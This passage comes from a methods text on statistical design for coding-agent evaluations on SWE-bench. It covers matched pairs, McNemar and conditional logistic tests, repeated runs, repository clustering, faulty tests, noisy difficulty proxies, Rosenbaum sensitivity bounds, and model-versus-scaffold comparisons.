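Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, used this test on files of project guidance that developers write for their agents, such as AGENTS.md. On all 11 tasks compared, Claude Code wrote fewer tokens to its prompt cache when it could look up guidance on request than when it had none. If the signs were random, the chance of all 11 agreeing would be 2/2¹¹, or 0.001. Khatri ran 12 such tests and multiplied the smallest p-value by 12 to correct for this, which still leaves 0.012.

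### Larger sets and leftover imbalance

Conditional logistic regression extends McNemar's test to sets of more than two tasks, and to pairs that still differ on a matching variable. It models the log-odds of success on a task in set s as

αₛ + βT + γx

Here T is 1 for tangled code and 0 for clean code, x is a variable such as log patch size, and αₛ is the set's own baseline. With 340 pairs there would be 340 baselines to estimate. The method avoids this by taking the number of successes in each set as given and modeling only which tasks they fall on. In a pair with one success, the chance that it belongs to the tangled-code task is

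σ(β + γ(x_tangled − x_clean))

The baseline cancels, and pairs with two successes or two failures drop out, as they do in McNemar's test. Without x, the estimate satisfies σ(β) = 10/26, so e^β = 10/16, and the odds of success are 16/10 = 1.6 times as high in clean code. Comparing the totals without pairing would give an odds ratio of (33/27)/(27/33) = 1.49. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* warns of the same bias toward 1 in medical case-control studies that ignore their matching.

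The term in x adjusts for differences in x that remain within a caliper or bin, such as the gap between the 80-line and 60-line averages among the large patches. *Unconditional or Conditional Logistic Regression Model for Age-Matched Case–Control Data?* argues more generally that a variable matched only within an interval still belongs in the model.

When several tangled-code tasks share a clean-code partner, they and the partner form one larger set, so the analysis counts the partner once rather than as several independent observations. The result is an odds ratio, which a maintainer will usually want converted into percentage points.

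### How much precision pairing adds

Pairing makes an estimate more precise if the two outcomes in a pair tend to go together. Let V be the variance of the outcome in each group and r the correlation within pairs. The variance of a difference is 2V for two unrelated tasks and 2V(1 − r) for a matched pair, so pairing reduces the number of observations needed by a factor of

2V / 2V(1 − r) = 1/(1 − r)

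*Geographic pair matching in large-scale cluster randomized trials* derives this formula for trials that pair neighboring areas, which, like matched tasks, are similar but distinct units. In the 60 pairs, r is 0.14, so the factor is 1.17 and the pairs are about as informative as 70 random pairs from the same tasks.

Kotawala measured the factor on a public leaderboard, using five open-weight language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Comparing all ten pairs of models on each of four question sets gave 40 comparisons. In all 40, a paired analysis needed fewer questions than an unpaired one, by a median factor of 2.15 (interquartile range 1.60 to 2.75, full range 1.33 to 5.39). The factors closely follow 1/(1 − r), and the median corresponds to a correlation r of about 0.53.

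These models only answered single questions, but agents seem to behave similarly. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on SWE-bench Verified, the variance of the difference between two agents' scores is about equal to the variance of one agent's score. That means 2V(1 − r) ≈ V, so r is about 0.5 and the factor is about 2.

Pairing different tasks improves precision much less than running both agents on the same task. Two agents on the same task face the same vague sentence in the issue, overly strict test and hard search for the faulty line, while two tasks matched on patch size share only the difficulty that patch size captures. If the matching variable is linearly related to the outcome and nothing else links the tasks, the correlation within pairs equals the share of outcome variance that the matching variable explains.

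That share can be very small. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.197 between patch size and success on SWE-bench Verified, which squares to 0.039 and gives a factor of 1.04. This correlation is for the agent's own patch, so the one for the reference patch may differ. Al-Haque and Johnson's 54 task properties explained much more, 40.6% of the variance in the proportion of successful runs. Perfect matching on the prediction from these properties would give a factor of about 1.7 for that outcome.

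Researchers should therefore match different tasks to remove bias, but not expect much extra precision. Dropping unmatched tasks can reduce precision. In the 200-task example, if researchers keep all the tasks, compare success rates within each patch size and average the two gaps, the standard error is 7.4 points instead of 8.4.

It is easy to apply the factor 1 − r to the wrong variance when planning a paired study. Kotawala gives the example of two models that score 65% and 60% with a correlation of r = 0.30. The study needs 1,028 questions, but multiplying the variance of a single score by 1 − r gives 515, which is too few because the variance of a difference depends on both scores.

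### Repeated runs

Running the agent five times on every task in the 60 pairs gives 300 results for each kind of code, but still only 60 pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that pooling all the runs gives the wrong standard error, because runs on the same task share its difficulty. The remedy is to average the runs on each task, take the difference within each pair and analyze the 60 differences.

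A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the average difference without assuming a normal distribution. The researcher draws 60 pairs at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each pair together and recalculates the average difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages forms the interval. Drawing individual runs instead of pairs would make the interval too narrow.

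*DreamBench-SWE* (2026) compares two systems on 60 tasks with up to three runs each, for 180 paired results in all. One system alone succeeded in 21 of these and the other alone in 15. An exact McNemar test that treated the 180 results as independent would give p = 0.41. The paper's test groups the runs by task and gives p = 0.52.

Whether to add runs or tasks depends on where the noise comes from. Following Miller, the variance of the average difference over N pairs with K runs per task is

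(ω² + v/K) / N

where ω² is the variance between pairs in the true difference and v is the run-to-run variance of the two tasks combined. Extra runs shrink only v/K, while extra pairs shrink everything. For a fixed total number of runs, it is therefore best to run each task once and use as many tasks as possible, if more tasks are available and cost nothing to prepare. Otherwise repeated runs are worth paying for until v/K is small compared with ω².

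*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which allow a rough estimate of the two parts of the variance. Devstral-2 resolved 63.5% of the tasks on average in the paper's own small scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. A single run on 500 randomly drawn tasks would have a standard error of 2.2 points, so randomness between runs accounts for about a quarter of the variance. The share is about half for DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, which resolved 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If these shares hold for weakly correlated pairs of different tasks, repeating the runs without limit would cut the variance by a quarter to a half, while doubling the number of pairs would cut it by half.

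Bjarnason and colleagues recommend using a power calculation to choose the number of runs. Their calculation keeps the 500 tasks fixed, so it can show whether a difference would reappear on those tasks but not whether the difference would hold on new ones.

Repeated runs help more when both members of a pair are the same task, because the shared difficulty cancels and ω² is small. Wang finds that run-to-run noise is then usually the larger part of the variance. In one comparison of two models during training, averaging the results of five successive checkpoints raised z from 1.7 to 3.5.

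*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) acknowledges that its sample size was poorly planned. The original power calculation called for a certain number of pairs, which the study reached by repeating 36 tasks. The final analysis treats the task as the unit, so the planned power no longer applies. With 36 tasks, the smallest difference in correctness the study could reliably detect was between 3 and 21 points, depending on the model.

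### Tasks from the same repository

Pairs from one repository can also resemble each other, for example if tangling does far more harm in Django than elsewhere. The usual correction multiplies the required number of pairs by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of pairs per repository, and the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how similar the differences within a repository are. With ten pairs per repository and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, which raises the required number of pairs from 340 to about 490.

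The design effect varies widely in practice. *OpenGameEval* (2026) has 84 tasks built on 11 shared game files. The ICC of the models' success rates was practically zero, so the design effect was 1.00. In Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects, one pair of models had an ICC of only 0.036. But because each subject had about 859 questions, the design effect was 31.5, which raised the number of questions needed to separate the two models from 432 to 13,621.

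When there are enough repositories, the bootstrap should draw whole repositories instead of pairs, which is simplest if both members of every pair come from the same repository. The 12 repositories in SWE-bench are too few to estimate the ICC precisely, so a useful check is whether the result holds when each repository is left out in turn. If the signal is a property of a whole module, the bootstrap should also keep that module's pairs together.

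### Tasks that are always or never solved

A contested task is one that some of the runs or agents studied solve and others fail. If an agent always fails or always solves a task, both with and without a context file, its results on that task don't show whether the file helps.

Khatri's study had this problem. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) attempted real changes from three Python repositories under three conditions: no guidance, the whole context file in the prompt, or guidance they could look up. Both agents attempted the same 15 tasks, and Codex attempted two more. They ran each task three times per condition. Claude Code's success rates were 53%, 56% and 56%, in that order, and Codex's were 59%, 57% and 53%. On most tasks, an agent's runs either all passed or all failed across the three conditions.

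The contested tasks also differed between the agents. Six of the 15 shared tasks were contested for only one agent, even though the agents' success rates across tasks were strongly correlated (0.75). Claude Code solved one task in all nine runs, while Codex solved it in six. On another task, Claude Code succeeded four times and Codex never did. Khatri had screened 84 candidate tasks with Codex to find contested ones, and four of these entered the study. However, a task chosen this way for one agent may be useless for the other.

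Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. Repeating each task more times can also help a lot, as one would expect when the same tasks appear in every condition. In the simulation behind Khatri's estimate, going from 3 to 10 runs with 17 tasks raises the power to detect a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%, which contradicts Khatri's claim that more repeats barely help.

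Screening out uncontested tasks saves runs, but the result then applies only to contested tasks. In Al-Haque and Johnson's data, 17.7% of tasks were contested. If a signal lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points on those tasks and has no effect on the rest, it lowers the rate over the whole collection by about 2.7 points. A maintainer who takes 15 points as the loss on ordinary work will overestimate the benefit of a cleanup.

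Testing agents on a subset of tasks preserves their ranking better than it preserves their scores. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) kept only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the order of the agents. Across the selection methods in that study, predictions of the agents' full-benchmark scores were much less reliable than predictions of their order.

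Screening is riskier for pairs of different tasks, because the agent attempts each task in only one kind of code. Suppose tangling turns ten tasks from always solved to never solved and leaves all others unchanged. A researcher who drops every task the agent never solves will drop those ten and miss the effect. But keeping tasks that are always or never solved can add noise, because a pair may contain one of each. Such a pair is discordant in every run, even if tangling has little to do with the difference, and repeating the runs can't reduce that noise.

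When the same task appears in both conditions, it is safer to screen with the studied agent in the baseline condition and then discard the screening runs. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) likewise requires a new baseline in the scaffold the developer will use, because a task with room for improvement in one scaffold may have none in another.

A graded outcome can make some screening unnecessary. Conn searched 113 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark for those where a single run reliably tracks an agent's overall score. With pass-or-fail scoring, 11 tasks met the chosen threshold, compared with 22 when the score was the fraction of fail-to-pass tests that the agent's patch made pass. Graded scoring can reveal an effect on tasks that no agent fully solves, but an effect on partial progress doesn't show that the agent would fully solve more of those tasks.

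## Checking for difficulty that the matching missed

In SWE-bench Verified, 12 tasks have a reference patch that changes at most ten lines in a single file, yet none of the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied solved any of them. Another 25 tasks with patches in the same range were each solved by all 19 agents. A researcher who matched on patch size could pair an unsolved task with a solved one. If most of the unsolved tasks happened to be in tangled code, the researcher would blame the tangling for the failures.

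### Twelve small fixes that no agent made

Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the two sets on 90 task features. The table shows patch size and the five features that differed significantly.

| Average per task | Never solved (12 tasks) | Always solved (25 tasks) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed in the reference patch | 4.75 | 3.76 | 0.24 |
| Failing-to-passing tests | 2.42 | 1.24 | below 0.001 |
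| Files containing those tests | 2.17 | 1.20 | 0.001 |
| Files in the test patch | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| Lines changed in the test patch | 21.25 | 12.64 | 0.025 |
| Issues with code that reproduces the bug | 67% | 24% | 0.014 |

The human time estimates don't indicate this difficulty either. Annotators expected four of the 12 fixes to take under 15 minutes and the other eight to take under an hour.

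Mehtiyev and Assunção read the best agents' runs to find out what went wrong. In one of the 12 tasks, matplotlib-23476, a plotting library doubles a figure's resolution on high-density screens and keeps the original value in a separate attribute. When a user saves a figure and loads it again, the library doubles the already doubled value, so the resolution goes from 200 to 400 to 800. The human fix is three lines that restore the original value before saving. The best agent found the right file and understood the doubling, but it spent 61 steps trying to stop it in four files that handle the display.

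In 10 of the 12 tasks, the agent reportedly located the bug but changed the wrong layer of the software, for example the code that calls a faulty function instead of the function itself. In the other two, one agent abandoned a correct fix and another didn't know how TeX formats mathematics.

This comparison shows that tasks with patches of similar size can have the largest possible difference in resolve rate. It doesn't measure how often that happens, because Mehtiyev and Assunção chose the two groups by outcome. The groups contain only 37 of the 500 tasks, and most pairs matched on patch size will be closer in difficulty than a never-solved task and an always-solved one.

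The evidence about *why* the groups differ is weaker. With 90 features tested at the 5% level, about 4.5 would be significant by chance, and five were. The small p-values are slightly stronger evidence, since 90 independent tests have only about a 9% chance of producing one below 0.001. But four of the five features measure the size of the tests, so they amount to roughly one finding. Among patches of five lines or fewer, the test-size differences were no longer significant, though with so few tasks a real difference could easily go undetected. The p-value of 0.24 for patch size doesn't show that the groups are balanced on it, because the patches of the unsolved tasks are on average about a quarter longer.

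The wrong-layer finding has a different problem. Mehtiyev and Assunção judged the agents' patches against the reference patch, and the benchmark's tests come from the same pull request as that patch. A correct fix in another layer would also differ from the reference patch, and would also fail if the tests accepted only the original solution.

### Faulty tests that look like difficulty

At least two of the 12 tasks seem to have tests that require details the issue never mentions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) uses both as examples. In django-16667, the issue is a request to stop a date widget from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the widget to return exactly the string "0-0-0". A developer could also stop the crash by having the widget return whatever the user typed, as it does for other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

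The issue in django-13794 is that a template filter fails to join an ordinary string to a lazy one (a string that Django computes only when it needs it). The test also requires that two lazy integers can be added. Mehtiyev and Assunção classify this failure as patching the symptom instead of the root cause. But a developer who had read only the issue might reasonably consider a repaired filter a complete fix.

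Aggarwal and Hu looked for overly specific tests in all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They gave two language models each issue and its tests, without the repository, the reference patch or any agent's results, and had each model judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task if both models answered no. On 206 tasks whose status was already known, this procedure flagged 89% of those with overly specific tests and 4% of the sound ones. Across the whole benchmark, it flagged 117 tasks.

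The 30 best submissions to the public leaderboard did far worse on flagged tasks, even among tasks with the same human time estimate.

| Estimated time | Share flagged | Resolve rate, flagged | Resolve rate, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over an hour | 58% | 16% | 68% |

Two tasks matched on estimated time can differ by more than 50 percentage points in resolve rate if one has a flag and the other doesn't.

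This doesn't show that the tests caused the failures, because flagged tasks might also be harder in other ways. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a model loosen the suspect requirements and regraded patches that had failed. On flagged tasks that none of the 30 submissions had solved, 545 of 745 regraded patches passed. Some of these may be wrong, since a looser test can let bad patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges. Still, many of the tasks that look impossible are probably within the agents' ability.

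Other audits also find many faults among unsolved tasks, although they define a fault differently. OpenAI audited tasks that o3 often failed and found faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforce one implementation, 5.1% have other faults, and in 18.8% the tests check behavior the description doesn't mention. For instance, the original pull request for sympy-18199 fixed three bugs, but the task describes only one. OpenAI didn't audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably, so its figure has no comparison group.

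In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) checked all 500 tasks by hand for mismatches between the issue and the human fix. They found mismatches in 14 of the 34 tasks (41%) that none of 131 agents had solved, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. Brand and Denain had earlier checked 40 tasks that five leading submissions all failed, and judged 14 of them invalid by a deliberately strict standard.

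Whether a task counts as unsolved also depends on which agents have tried it. The 19 agents left 55 tasks unsolved, but *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) lists only 27 that none of 166 public runs solved, so at least 28 of the 55 were solvable. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% on the Vals AI leaderboard, which means it failed about 15 tasks and must have solved roughly 12 or more of those 27.

A pass on a badly specified task isn't always a sign of skill. The agent may have worked out the missing detail from the repository, but it may also have guessed it or seen it in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task, django-14725, require a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue doesn't ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

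Familiarity from training can make a task easier than its patch suggests. If tangled modules are older and their fixes appear more often in training data, this familiarity would hide some of the harm from tangling. Matching on issue date reduces that risk.

Switching to another benchmark doesn't avoid faulty tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents, and finds tests that reject valid fixes in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks. A task counted only if an agent wrote a patch that followed the task description, differed from the reference patch in the suspect detail, and failed the tests. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repairs or removes 66% of the benchmark's tasks, but it counts more kinds of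 defects, including tests that are too weak.

Faulty tests bias a matched comparison only if they are more common on one side of the pairs. That could happen if pull requests in tangled code tend to fix several bugs at once, because their tests would cover more than the issue describes. A maintainer who wants to know the total effect of tangling should still exclude this part of the gap, because a benchmark's hidden tests don't grade work on the maintainer's own project.

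The remedy is to flag tasks using only the issue and tests, then drop the flagged tasks or match on the flag before looking at any results. Dropping every unsolved task instead would wrongly remove tasks that agents failed because of the tangling.

### How much confounding a noisy proxy leaves

Difficulty proxies also contain ordinary noise. Brand and Denain mention four tasks that were estimated to take under 15 minutes each. When the evaluation organization METR gave them to engineers, the engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Matching on a noisy proxy therefore removes only part of the confounding from difficulty.

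Let D be a task's true difficulty, with average μ₁ in tangled code and μ₀ in clean code. The proxy P is the true difficulty plus random noise e:

P = D + e

The reliability r is the share of the proxy's variance, within each kind of code, that comes from true difficulty:

r = Var(D) / (Var(D) + Var(e))

Now take a task in tangled code whose proxy has the value p. Because part of any unusual value is noise, the best guess of its difficulty lies between p and the average for tangled code:

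E[D | P = p, tangled] = μ₁ + r(p − μ₁)

For clean code, replace μ₁ with μ₀. Subtracting the two expressions gives the expected difference in difficulty between two tasks with the same proxy value:

(1 − r)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Suppose that tasks in tangled code are harder by 0.8 standard deviations on average and that r is 0.6. Matching then leaves a difference of (1 − 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.32 standard deviations, even if the patches in every pair have exactly the same length. The difference remains because a 20-line patch in tangled code is more likely than one elsewhere to belong to a hard task whose fix happened to be short.

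The formula assumes that the noise has nothing to do with true difficulty or with tangling, that r is the same in both kinds of code, and that expected difficulty rises in a straight line with the proxy. The most doubtful assumption is that tangling doesn't affect the noise. If tangled code lengthens patches by an amount b without making the tasks harder, the remaining difference is

(1 − r)(μ₁ − μ₀) − rb

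With b = 0.8 standard deviations, this is 0.32 − 0.48 = −0.16, so the matched tasks in tangled code are now the easier ones. This makes tangling look less harmful than it is.

We can apply the original formula to the invented example with 200 tasks, where matching on patch size cut the gap from 22 points to 10. It removed 12 points of confounding. If success falls in a straight line with difficulty, these 12 points are a share r of all the confounding, and the amount left is

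12 × (1 − r) / r

With r = 0.6, another 8 points of the gap come from difficulty and the true effect is only 2 points. With r = 0.8, the true effect is 7 points. At r = 12/22, or 0.55, nothing is left of it. (These figures are rough, because the example sorts patches into just two sizes.)

A reliability of 0.6 is probably too high. In this model, the reliability r is the square of the correlation between proxy and difficulty. If the rank correlation of 0.399 that Krsteski and Meyer reached is close to the ordinary correlation, r for their best predictor is about 0.16. Al-Haque and Johnson's 54 task properties explained 40.6% of the variance in the share of successful runs, and patch size alone would explain less.

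Adding another proxy helps if its noise is independent. The average of two such proxies, each with reliability r, has a reliability of 2r/(1 + r), which is 0.75 when r is 0.6. In the example, this reduces the remaining confounding from 8 points to 5, so the estimated effect of tangling falls from 10 points to 7. Confounding still accounts for 5 of those 7 points, so the 3-point drop doesn't mean the problem is solved.

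An estimate that doesn't change when another difficulty proxy is added is reassuring only if the proxies would miss different things. Patch size and human time estimates can both miss an overly strict test. For a code signal, adding a flag for faulty tests or a rating of the issue's clarity would therefore be more useful than adding another measure of the patch.

### A hidden factor large enough to explain the gap

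Researchers can also ask how strong a single hidden factor would have to be to produce the whole effect. Suppose that some factor lowers an agent's success rate by 40 percentage points and that, within the matched pairs, it is 25 points more common in tangled code. It then creates a gap of

0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10

or 10 points, even if tangling does nothing. For example, let the agent solve 59% of tasks without the factor and 19% of tasks with it. If 10% of the clean-code tasks have it, the agent solves 0.90 × 59 + 0.10 × 19 = 55% of them. If 35% of the tangled-code tasks have it, the agent solves 45%. These are the success rates in the 60 matched pairs.

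Real data help to judge whether such a factor is plausible. In Aggarwal and Hu's results, tasks flagged for faulty tests have a resolve rate about 52 points lower than unflagged tasks in the same time band. If faulty tests caused that entire difference, they would need to be about 19 percentage points more common in tangled code (10/0.52) to explain a 10-point gap.

The share of flagged tasks ranges from 13% to 58% across the time bands, but only from 20% to 31% among the seven repositories with at least 20 tasks. Pairs that differ in estimated time could therefore easily have a 19-point imbalance. For pairs from the same repository and time band to have that imbalance, the rate of faulty tests would have to vary more between modules of a project than between whole projects. That seems less likely, although several weaker factors could add up to the same bias.

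### Rosenbaum's sensitivity bounds

Rosenbaum developed a way to check for difficulty that the matching missed without naming the hidden factor. It calculates how much hidden bias would make a significant result lose its significance.

If matching worked as well as randomization, either task in a pair that matches on every measured variable would be equally likely to be the one in tangled code. Rosenbaum's method allows a hidden factor to multiply or divide these odds by up to Γ (gamma). Γ = 1 means no hidden bias, and Γ = 2 means the odds could be as uneven as 2 to 1.

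If tangling has no effect, the agent would have got the same result on each task in either kind of code. In a discordant pair, one of the tasks was going to fail anyway, and the only question is whether it is the one in tangled code. The worst case is a factor that always makes the task that fails the likelier one to be in tangled code. The chance that the failure falls on the tangled side is then at most

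p = Γ / (1 + Γ)

Take a study with 600 pairs. In 160 pairs the agent solves only the clean-code task, and in 100 it solves only the tangled-code task, so the gap is again 10 points. For each Γ, McNemar's test uses p in place of one half:

z = (160 − 260p) / √(260p(1 − p))

| Γ | Largest chance of failure on the tangled side | Expected number out of 260 | z | Largest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
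| 1 | 50.0% | 130.0 | 3.72 | 0.0002 |
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 136.2 | 2.96 | 0.003 |
| 1.25 | 55.6% | 144.4 | 1.94 | 0.052 |
| 1.6 | 61.5% | 160.0 | 0 | 1 |

The result loses significance at a Γ of about 1.25. Even though its p-value is 0.0002, hidden bias that shifts the odds from 50:50 to about 56:44 could make it nonsignificant. By comparison, the association between heavy smoking and death from lung cancer in Rosenbaum's book stays significant up to a Γ of about 5.

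The bound is pessimistic, since it assumes that the hidden factor predicts almost perfectly which task in a pair will fail. We can relax this by splitting Γ into two parts. Suppose that exactly one task in a discordant pair has the factor, which multiplies the odds of being the tangled task by Λ and the odds of being the failed task by Δ. The odds that the tangled task is also the failed one are then

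Γ = (ΛΔ + 1) / (Λ + Δ)

The numerator covers the two cases in which the tangled task is the one that fails, one where it has the factor and one where the other task does. Setting both Λ and Δ to 2 gives 5/4 = 1.25. So a factor that doubles both the odds that a task is in tangled code and the odds that it fails would be enough. A vague issue text or a strict test might well have both effects.

At a Γ of 1.25, hidden bias could, in the worst case, leave the evidence too weak to meet the usual significance threshold. This doesn't mean that a hidden factor of that strength exists or that the true effect is zero, and Γ isn't a probability of bias. For hidden bias to account for the full observed split, Γ would have to reach 160/100 = 1.6.

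If the proportions stay the same, adding pairs can raise the threshold, but not past a Γ of 1.6. With 6,000 pairs, the result would stay significant up to a Γ of about 1.48. The split of 16 to 10 in the original 60 pairs isn't significant even at Γ = 1, so there is no significant result for this analysis to test.

### Negative controls and tighter calipers

The calculations so far show how hidden difficulty could affect the comparison. A negative control can sometimes detect it. This involves repeating the comparison with an outcome that hidden difficulty can affect but the signal can't.

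For model signals, other agents' results on the same tasks provide such an outcome. Suppose an agent succeeds 10 percentage points less often on tasks where its run was long than on their matched partners. The researcher then checks how a second agent did on the same pairs. The length of one agent's run can't change another agent's result, so if the second agent also does 7 points worse on the tasks where the first agent's run was long, and this isn't chance, the matching has missed some difficulty. If the two agents have similar ability, run length could then explain only about 3 points of the first agent's gap.

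This doesn't work for a code signal, because the other agent has to work with the same tangled code. A better control is to give a model only the issue text and ask it to predict what the tests will require, such as the value a function should return. If it does worse on the tangled-code tasks, those tasks have vaguer issues or stricter tests. Aggarwal and Hu suggest a similar experiment, with and without the repository, to distinguish memory from inference. Studies that produce two versions of the same code can use calibration tasks as negative controls.

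A negative control detects only the kinds of difficulty that affect it. For example, a model without the code won't reveal that the bugs in tangled modules are harder to reproduce. A null result from a small sample is also weak evidence, so the researcher should report a confidence interval for the control, as for the main comparison.

A researcher can check for remaining differences on the matching variable by tightening the caliper, for example by repeating the analysis with calipers of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 standard deviations, chosen in advance. If the gap shrinks as the caliper narrows, unequal patch sizes within pairs may have caused part of it.

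The gap can also change because a narrower caliper drops some tasks. An evaluator can separate this effect from that of closer matching by taking the tangled-code tasks that still have a partner under the narrow caliper and comparing them with both their old and new partners. If the gap is smaller with the new partners, closer matching reduced it. If it stays at 10 points throughout, patch size is probably balanced well enough, but the 0.32 standard deviations of hidden difficulty in the earlier calculation would remain.

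### Residuals from a difficulty model

Hidden difficulty should also show up in tasks that turn out much harder or easier than their visible properties suggest. Krsteski and Meyer look for such tasks with a model of difficulty. They assembled 415,470 results from 17 benchmarks, fitted a Rasch difficulty β to each task, and trained a regression to predict it from the task's description and other information available before any agent runs. The residual for task t is

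rₜ = z(βₜ) − ẑₜ

where z(βₜ) is the fitted difficulty in standard deviations from the benchmark's average and ẑₜ is the prediction. A positive residual means that agents found the task harder than predicted, perhaps because of a faulty test. A negative one means that they found it easier, perhaps because they had seen the solution in training.

The residual has the expected sign on both tasks tested from OpenAI's audit. Agents solved django-14725, the task that requires `edit_only`, only 9% of the time, and its residual is 1.46 − 0.05 = +1.41. GPT-5.2 had reproduced the human fix for django-11451 from a short hint. Agents solved that task 71.8% of the time, and its residual is −0.51 − 0.05 = −0.56.

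Two examples whose residuals have the expected sign are little evidence, and the model adds almost nothing to what the success rates alone would suggest, because it predicts the same nearly average difficulty, 0.05, for both tasks. The residuals also aren't very unusual. If the predictions explain 16% of the variance, residuals have a standard deviation of √0.84, or about 0.92. Roughly 6% of tasks, or about 30 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, would then have a residual above +1.41, and more than a quarter would have one below −0.56. Most of these residuals would result from poor prediction rather than a faulty or memorized task.

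Because the predictor is so weak, residuals are useful mainly for choosing which tasks to inspect. A large residual alone doesn't justify dropping a task, because the residual depends on agents' results and so includes any harm from tangling.

It is safer to have reviewers read the tasks with the largest positive and negative residuals, and a random sample of the rest, without telling them which tasks the agents solved or which come from tangled code. If they find a recurring fault, such as tests that import a function that isn't named in the issue, the researcher can write a rule to detect it and apply that rule to every task, solved or not, before matching again.

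## Comparing different agents on the same task

When two agents attempt the same task, the task serves as its own control, so the researcher doesn't need a difficulty proxy or a caliper. Such pairs are easy to obtain because SWE-bench's maintainers publish task-by-task results for the agents on their leaderboard. The results form a table with a row for each agent and a column for each task, and every column with at least one success and one failure provides a comparison.

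What varies within a column is the agent, whose general ability can distort these comparisons much as difficulty distorts comparisons between tasks.

The table also has to be nearly complete. If teams could leave out the tasks their agents handle badly, two agents' scores would no longer be based on the same tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção had 9,374 of the 9,500 possible trajectories for 19 agents on 500 tasks.

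### Why failed runs can be both longer and shorter

Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the scaffold and benchmark. Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that failed runs were longer within each of their agents, by between 14% for OpenHands with GPT-5 and 112% for SWE-agent with a 32-billion-parameter model.

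They then used the columns of the table to compare different agents on the same task. All 19 agents solved 29 of the tasks and none solved 55, which left 416 contested tasks that some agents solved and others failed. For each contested task, they calculated the difference between the average number of steps taken by the agents that succeeded and by those that failed. This time the effect was in the opposite direction, with successful agents averaging 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6 (Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the 416 differences, p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁹). Successful agents took more steps on 263 of the tasks (63%).

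Both results can occur even if length has nothing to do with success. Suppose two agents attempt 100 easy and 100 hard tasks, and the number of steps depends only on the agent and the task's difficulty.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 40 steps, solves 90 | 60 steps, solves 60 |
| Weak agent | 20 steps, solves 60 | 40 steps, solves 10 |

The strong agent's failures average 56 steps and its successes 48, because most of its failures are on hard tasks. The weak agent's failures average 34 steps and its successes 23. If the two agents' results are independent among tasks of the same kind, the strong agent alone solves 90 tasks and the weak agent alone solves 10. On these 100 tasks, the successful run is 20 steps longer than the failed run when the strong agent succeeds and 20 steps shorter when the weak agent does, so it is 16 steps longer on average.

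The within-task comparison replaces confounding by difficulty with confounding by ability. It doesn't show that longer runs cause success, or that a higher step limit would help a weak agent. Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge this when they describe their method, but their abstract and the summary of their result in *Failure as a Process* (2026) mention only the control for task difficulty.

Stronger agents plausibly take more steps. In the same data, agents with higher resolve rates tend to wait longer before their first edit (rank correlation 0.68) and to spend more of their steps on tests and other checks (0.50). Mehtiyev and Assunção present these habits as strategies that separate success from failure. But the correlations are across 19 agents, so a better model could account for both the habits and the successes. One exception to the pattern is the Trae scaffold with the model Doubao,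 which resolved 78.5% of the tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on checks.

Steps aren't the same unit in every scaffold. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that SWE-agent usually took two to three times as many steps as OpenHands.

A complete table makes it possible to adjust for the agent and the task together:

adjusted steps = steps − agent's average − task's average + overall average

In the invented example, the strong agent takes 40 steps on easy tasks. It averages 50 steps overall, easy tasks average 30 across agents, and the average of all runs is 40, so the adjusted length is 40 − 50 − 30 + 40 = 0. The other three combinations also give zero, so the adjusted data correctly show no relation between length and success. With real data, the logarithm of the step count is a better measure, since one agent may take twice as many steps as another rather than 20 more. The adjustment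 still doesn't account for trouble that one agent has with a particular task. Only comparing repeated runs of that agent on that task holds this fixed.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

Mehtiyev and Assunção used the same table to test whether the model or the scaffold matters more. Resolve rates differed by up to 51.5 percentage points among six models in SWE-agent and by up to 31.5 points among six in OpenHands. The gap between two scaffolds running the same model was 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that success depends mainly on the model and that the scaffold matters less with each generation of models.

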